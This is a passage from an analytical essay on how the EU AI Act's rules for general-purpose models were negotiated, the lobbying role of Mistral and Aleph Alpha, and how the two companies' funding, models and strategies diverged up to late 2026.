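| Legal form | Duties in the statute | Codes of conduct with a mandatory model card | Duties in the statute; a voluntary code of practice as one way to meet them |
| Tiers | One | One | Two, with a presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Documentation | All models | Model card for all models | All models except open-source ones in the lower tier |
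| Risk reduction and testing | All models, with independent experts | Test results on the model card | Upper tier only |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training data, for generative models | Nothing | Compliance policy and training summary, for all models |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first, possible after repeated breaches | Fines from August 2026 |

The governments got much lighter duties for most models. A provider in the lower tier doesn't have to reduce risks to democracy or the environment, hire outside evaluators or run a quality management system. But the governments lost on the points they had made a matter of principle. The duties are in a statute, the Commission can fine companies that ignore them, and there are two tiers.

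### Which models cross the line

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^23 operations

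That is about one twenty-fourth of the threshold, but above 10^23, the level the European Commission later adopted as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The provider would have the duties in Article 53 but not those in Article 55.

Luminous-supreme, Aleph Alpha's largest released model in 2023, also had 70 billion parameters. It would have needed about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, far more than developers were using at the time. The planned Luminous-World, with 300 billion parameters, would have reached it with about 5.6 trillion. Mistral 7B was far below it. So when the negotiators made their deal, the strict tier covered no model that either company had released. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. None of Aleph Alpha's released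 models came close.

Hacker said that Spain had first proposed setting the line at 10^26 operations, which would probably have left out even GPT-4, and that he would have preferred 10^24. He also cited an estimate from The Future Society, a think tank, that a model trained with 10^24 operations costs around €60 million to develop and that complying with rules like Parliament's would add about 1%. That comes to €600,000, more than half of Aleph Alpha's sales in 2023, but a company that can find €60 million for one model can probably pay that too. Hacker said that anyone who wants to play in the Champions League has to follow its rules. The objection about cost was much stronger for small models, which the final Act exempted from most of the expensive duties.

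### Approval, and the two chief executives

Macron criticised the deal in Toulouse on 11 December, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The French and German governments withheld their approval for some weeks. Germany announced at the end of January that it would vote for the Act, and on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states, including France, endorsed the text. The European Parliament adopted it on 13 March.

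By then, both companies had accepted the Act. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called the current version "fine" and credited "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory quotes both remarks as signs of victory. But the companies had asked for no binding duties on models, and the remarks show only that they could live with the result. A chief executive also has every reason to assure customers that a new law will cause no trouble. Mensch still objected to the transparency rules, which he feared would force Mistral to disclose trade secrets.

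### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, two weeks before Parliament's vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The timing was awkward because Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to an American oligopoly.

Bertuzzi, who reported that Mistral's talks with Microsoft overlapped with its lobbying, also raised the possibility that the deal was already being prepared during the trilogues. Many people involved in the negotiations had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case. Green MEPs asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft in breach of the transparency rules. The Commission said it would look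 at the partnership under competition law, which would not address the MEPs' question about transparency.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which gives the fullest account of the suspicion, prints no reply from either Mistral or Microsoft. The case against the two companies rests on timing and a shared interest. None of the critics has produced evidence that Microsoft directed or paid for Mistral's lobbying, which they would need to show that Mistral was a front. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, which its founders stated publicly in June 2023. It also needed computing power and customers, and Microsoft had both. Microsoft's €15 million was about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first round, so it is hard to see it as payment for a lobbying campaign. A more ordinary explanation is that Microsoft saw a sympathetic European company making its argument and left it to do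 so. Still, ministers who defended Mistral in the name of independence from American companies had good reason to want to know about the talks.

### Did the start-ups tip the scales?

Corporate Europe Observatory's central claim is that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". This combines two claims, one about the governments' position and one about the law.

The evidence on the governments is fairly good, particularly for France. Taylor Wessing notes that the Council first put obligations on general-purpose AI into its draft under the French presidency, in the first half of 2022. Cédric O was France's digital minister for most of that time. A presidency drafts for all the member states, so the text may not have been what France wanted, but by late 2023 France was leading the opposition to rules of this kind. In between, ChatGPT had come out and Mistral had been founded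 in France. The German government ended up taking Aleph Alpha's position after months of meetings with the company.

But others were also pressing German ministers for lighter rules. In a motion before the Bundestag, the opposition Christian Democrats complained that members of their group had twice sent Digital Minister Wissing urgent letters asking for such rules, and that disputes inside the coalition had kept him from acting on them. One of their MPs, Reinhard Brandl, told the digital committee on 15 November that 73% of large models came from the United States and 15% from China, and that Germany should be asking how to get more of them built in Europe. A minister could reach the same conclusion from those figures without meeting Andrulis. The main industry federations also wanted lighter rules. Italy signed the non-paper too, although neither company was Italian.

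Lobbying by large American companies is a weaker explanation for the November joint paper. These companies had made the argument first, and they had plenty of access to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. Yet the Commission wrote the compromise that preserved the two tiers. The American companies probably helped most by making the argument familiar. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could then give a French or German minister a domestic reason to adopt it.

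The claim about the law is much harder to defend, because it relies on comparing the final Act with Parliament's June text. Parliament had abandoned equal duties for all models by the end of October, before the non-paper existed. The final Act looks rather similar to Spain's draft of 5 November, with documentation and copyright duties for everyone and risk assessment for the most powerful models. The companies may also have helped bring about the October retreat, but the published evidence of their influence is mostly about the governments' later revolt, which changed less than either side claimed. The clearest gain for either start-up after October was the open-source exemption, which the three governments had not mentioned in their paper. On 7 December, Hacker described it as a recent push and did not know whether the negotiators had agreed to it.

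## How the companies diverged, November 2023 to December 2026

### The $500 million round

Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million on 6 November 2023, three days before the three governments' objection broke up the talks in Brussels. The backers included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. For a few weeks, Aleph Alpha looked richer than Mistral.

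On either of two published figures, less than a quarter of the announced sum was equity. The German business press later reported that investors had paid about €110 million for shares. A foundation set up by Schwarz's owner, Dieter Schwarz, had promised roughly €300 million for research, and the rest was orders that the backers intended to place. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Aleph Alpha's total venture funding at about $126 million, which is slightly too low to include both the €110 million and the earlier rounds.

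Aleph Alpha had less than €1 million in revenue in 2023, so it needed help on the commercial side. Research money pays for scientists, but a company cannot simply move it into sales or customer support. Customer orders provide work as well as income.

### Leaving the race

Aleph Alpha had still not released Luminous-World, the large language model (LLM) promised for 2023, when it changed its business strategy in late summer 2024. It would now sell PhariaAI, software that companies and public bodies can use to build and run their own AI applications. Fortune (2024) reported that the company still planned to develop language models but no longer built its business around them or tried to outperform OpenAI and Meta. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis said. He said it did not justify the investment, citing the cost and consolidation among AI developers.

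Pharia-1, which Aleph Alpha released with PhariaAI, had seven billion parameters, a tenth as many as Luminous-supreme. It came in two versions, one of them tuned for sensitive topics. The Decoder reported that the company trained both in seven languages and considered them on a par with open models of similar size. Aleph Alpha published the weights and the training code, but only for non-commercial research and education. Mistral had released a model of the same size a year earlier that any business could use for free.

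Andrulis was right that a model alone was not much of a business, and Mistral soon reached a similar conclusion. It added tools for building applications, teams that adapt models for individual customers, and later its own computing centres, while continuing to train large models. Aleph Alpha had perhaps €110 million in new equity and very little revenue, so it could hardly have afforded to do both.

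### Schwarz and Cohere

Aleph Alpha grew more dependent on Schwarz as its ambitions shrank. PhariaAI runs on STACKIT, the group's cloud service, although customers can also install it on their own machines. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025, and Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri, a former Lidl manager, took over. Schwarz Digits, the group's technology arm, describes Aleph Alpha as "an integral part" of its portfolio on its web page *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*.

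On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced that they would combine. Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models to businesses and governments. According to Deutscher, it had revenue of $240 million in 2025 and was valued at $7 billion that September. The two companies signed the agreement on 16 September 2026. Under the terms reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026), the combined company will keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. Scheer will become chief operating officer, and Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach will run research.

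Both companies call this a merger, but a source familiar with the deal told Riehl's publication, BetaKit, that Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha. The reported ownership split supports that, though it comes from a weak source, an online directory of European software called Europe Alternatives. It describes an exchange of shares that leaves Cohere's shareholders with about 90% of the company and Aleph Alpha's with about 10%. If that is right and the reported $20 billion valuation holds, Aleph Alpha's owners will have shares worth about $2 billion, roughly 16 times the venture funding the company raised. That would be far from a financial failure, although the gain exists only on paper so far. The deal still needed regulators' approval in September, and by early December 2026 neither company had announced its completion.

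Schwarz has promised to put €500 million into the combined company and lead its next funding round. It will also supply computing power and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, spoke of creating "a Canadian-German champion". German ministers had wanted a German champion in 2023, but a Canadian owner still gives their ministries a supplier outside the United States and China.

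### Kolibri

Seventeen days after signing, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, its largest model yet. Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters and uses 3.46 billion of them for each token, according to TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026). This design is called a mixture of experts. The network contains many smaller sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Running Kolibri takes enough memory to hold all 78 billion parameters, but only about as much arithmetic per token as a model with 3.5 billion. Kolibri can also take in up to a million tokens at once and has four reasoning modes.

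Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri from scratch on computers in Germany and Finland, according to Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026). The model's technical report has more than 60 authors, according to the reference list of *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of multilingual language models. Aleph Alpha had about that many employees in total at the end of 2023.

Aleph Alpha kept building models but stopped competing to build the strongest ones. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) found that the company's reasoning model was not the strongest with open weights, and that its advantages were in German, compliance with European law and efficiency. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, Aleph Alpha intends the model for public administration and industry, much the same customers as in 2022.

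Kolibri is also far below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. Training compute for a mixture of experts depends on the active parameters, so the rule of thumb gives:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 3.46 × 10^9) ≈ 4.8 × 10^14 tokens

Aleph Alpha would have had to train on about 480 trillion tokens to reach the stricter tier, many times what developers normally use. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, commercially or not. If Aleph Alpha also meets the Act's disclosure conditions, it can claim the open-source exemption that did not help it in 2023. Pharia-1's non-commercial licence would not have qualified.

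### Mistral's rise

Mistral raised €385 million in December 2023, a month after Aleph Alpha announced its own funding round. That was more than three times the equity in Aleph Alpha's round. Mistral's later rounds were larger.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed | about €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz | about €1.9 billion |
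| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | General Catalyst | about €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics | over €21 billion |

These rounds total about €5.8 billion. The last one nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026). Mistral's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company and reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's revenue was running at more than $400 million a year.

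Some of those customers also own part of Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led the 2025 round, and Luxembourg, whose central administration uses Mistral's models, joined the 2026 one. Mistral's customer list and investor list are therefore not independent signs of confidence in the company, though the sales are still real.

Despite its political profile, Mistral earns only a minority of its software revenue from public bodies, according to Mensch. At his sworn hearing in the Assemblée nationale on 12 May 2026, he estimated from memory that they accounted for 20% of it, and French public bodies for 10%. He named the armed forces ministry and local authorities as French clients, and said that France's central administration used Mistral on a much smaller scale than Luxembourg did.

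Mistral's models do not lead the field. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight ones from Chinese developers. Mensch told the committee that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability credited to Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its skill at hacking. Even if that is true, a flaw is easier to find once somebody has shown that it exists. Mistral has a better claim to be the leading European developer, and it now markets itself largely on that basis. According to the September announcement, buyers no longer ask who has the most powerful model, but how to use AI without giving up control. That view suits Mistral because it does not have the most powerful model, but Schwarz and Cohere are betting large sums on the same idea.

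### Buying electricity

Mistral will spend much of the new money on computing. Mensch told the committee that the company already owned the largest AI computing cluster in France, had a 25-megawatt site in Sweden, and planned an 80-megawatt site in France for 2027. The company aims to reach one gigawatt by 2029. He said that American companies would claim Europe's spare electricity within about two years, and that European developers would then have nowhere to run their models, however good they were.

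He also put the cost of a gigawatt at about €50 billion. At that price, the entire September round would cover around 6% of the target. Mistral does not have to raise all of the money, since it buys and connects the servers and leaves the buildings, transformers and cooling to partners. But it will need debt and foreign capital, and lenders want customers under contract first. Mensch complained that European governments and companies do not commit far enough ahead to satisfy lenders.

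Deputies pressed Mensch about Campus IA, a €35 billion data-centre project southeast of Paris in which Abu Dhabi's fund MGX and Nvidia are partners. He called Mistral's part in it very minor and defended the foreign money by saying that France has no pension funds able to invest on this scale. Asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, he said that venture capital firms held less than 30% of it, that it turned down offers and that it wanted to go public eventually. Bpifrance has a seat on Mistral's board.

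### Explaining the gap

Capital is the best-documented difference between the two companies, but it is a poor explanation on its own, because successful companies tend to attract money. Mistral's first round is more useful evidence. Investors backed the founders before there was a product, so in that sense talent attracted the capital. The early models also fit this explanation. Mistral 7B led open models of its size in Mistral's own tests, while Aleph Alpha's Luminous only matched GPT-3.

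The case that open release caused Mistral's success is weaker than the company suggests. Open release surely helped Mistral become known, because developers everywhere could try Mistral 7B. By contrast, Dingemanse (2025), who writes for an index of open AI models, could not even find the Luminous model that Aleph Alpha advertised on its website. But free downloads bring in no money, and Mistral kept its strongest model closed in 2024, when it most needed revenue. Only Mistral could show how many paying customers came to it through the free models.

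Aleph Alpha's choice of customers probably hurt it. Cities and ministries buy slowly, want a lot of individual attention and often start with a pilot. Aleph Alpha's 2023 sales fit that explanation, although a weak product would explain them just as well. Mistral sold to large companies and could offer them all the same model.

State support differed less between the two companies than one might expect. German ministers gave Aleph Alpha at least as much attention as French ministers gave Mistral, judging by the meetings on record, and German public bodies were among Aleph Alpha's first customers. Unlike Germany, France took shares in its company, through Bpifrance. This helped Mistral, but Bpifrance was one of many investors, and American funds led each of Mistral's first three funding rounds.

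Andrulis's explanation was that the field had become too expensive and too concentrated, which was also true for Mistral. This explains why a company with Aleph Alpha's funds was wise to leave the race in 2024, but not why it had so much less money than Mistral. The founders' reputations seem to be the best available explanation for that.

Regulation does not explain the gap either. Both companies faced the same Act, and its duties on models began to apply only in August 2025, a year after Aleph Alpha changed course. Andrulis had warned in 2023 that the draft was already putting off customers. Aleph Alpha may have lost some contracts because of this, but the draft should have affected Mistral too.

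### The law after 2024

Both companies signed the voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which covers the Act's duties for AI models. Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed, while Meta refused. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it could matter a good deal to Mistral but hardly at all to Aleph Alpha.

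In the same month, Mensch joined more than 40 other European chief executives in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The request covered both the duties on general-purpose models, which were about to take effect, and the rules for high-risk uses. This went further than Mistral's position in 2023, when it had argued that the law should regulate applications instead of models.

The Commission gave him half of this in its AI omnibus, an amending law that it proposed in November 2025. The omnibus would postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. By May 2026 the delay was settled enough for Cédric O to speak of it as done. Both start-ups had called the high-risk rules the right approach, but the duties on general-purpose models, which they had opposed in 2023,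 were not postponed and took effect on time.

Mensch told the committee in 2026 that Europe's main burden was the lack of a single market, which had forced him to set up companies in some ten countries, each with its own labour law, taxes and rules on stock options. He mentioned the AI Act along with data protection and copyright law, and said the three sets of rules cover much of the same data but are not fully consistent. Mistral employs five people on compliance, which Mensch called tedious but manageable for a company of its size, though he said it would frighten somebody just starting out. Five salaries are a small cost for a company worth €21 billion, but five people would have been a twelfth of Aleph Alpha's staff in 2023.

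He also argued that regulation cannot protect European companies, because it favours whoever can afford to comply, and because American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels and win the arguments over how to apply new rules. Critics credit his own company with having swayed France in 2023. A few minutes later, Mistral's public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, supported new rules that would favour European suppliers in public procurement, which EU institutions were discussing alongside a planned Cloud and AI Development Act. She also wanted a strict definition of a sovereign cloud. A legal entity "vaguely established" in a country should not be enough, she said, if foreign entities control the company.

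Mensch added that when foreigners fully control a European company, its revenue goes back to their headquarters. He and Herblin-Stoop were talking mainly about American firms. But Cohere and Aleph Alpha had announced their deal 18 days earlier, and shareholders of Canadian-led Cohere would reportedly hold nine-tenths of the combined company. A definition like the one Mistral proposed could exclude that company, Mistral's main rival for European government contracts, from the preference, even with a second headquarters in Berlin and a German retailer supplying the servers.
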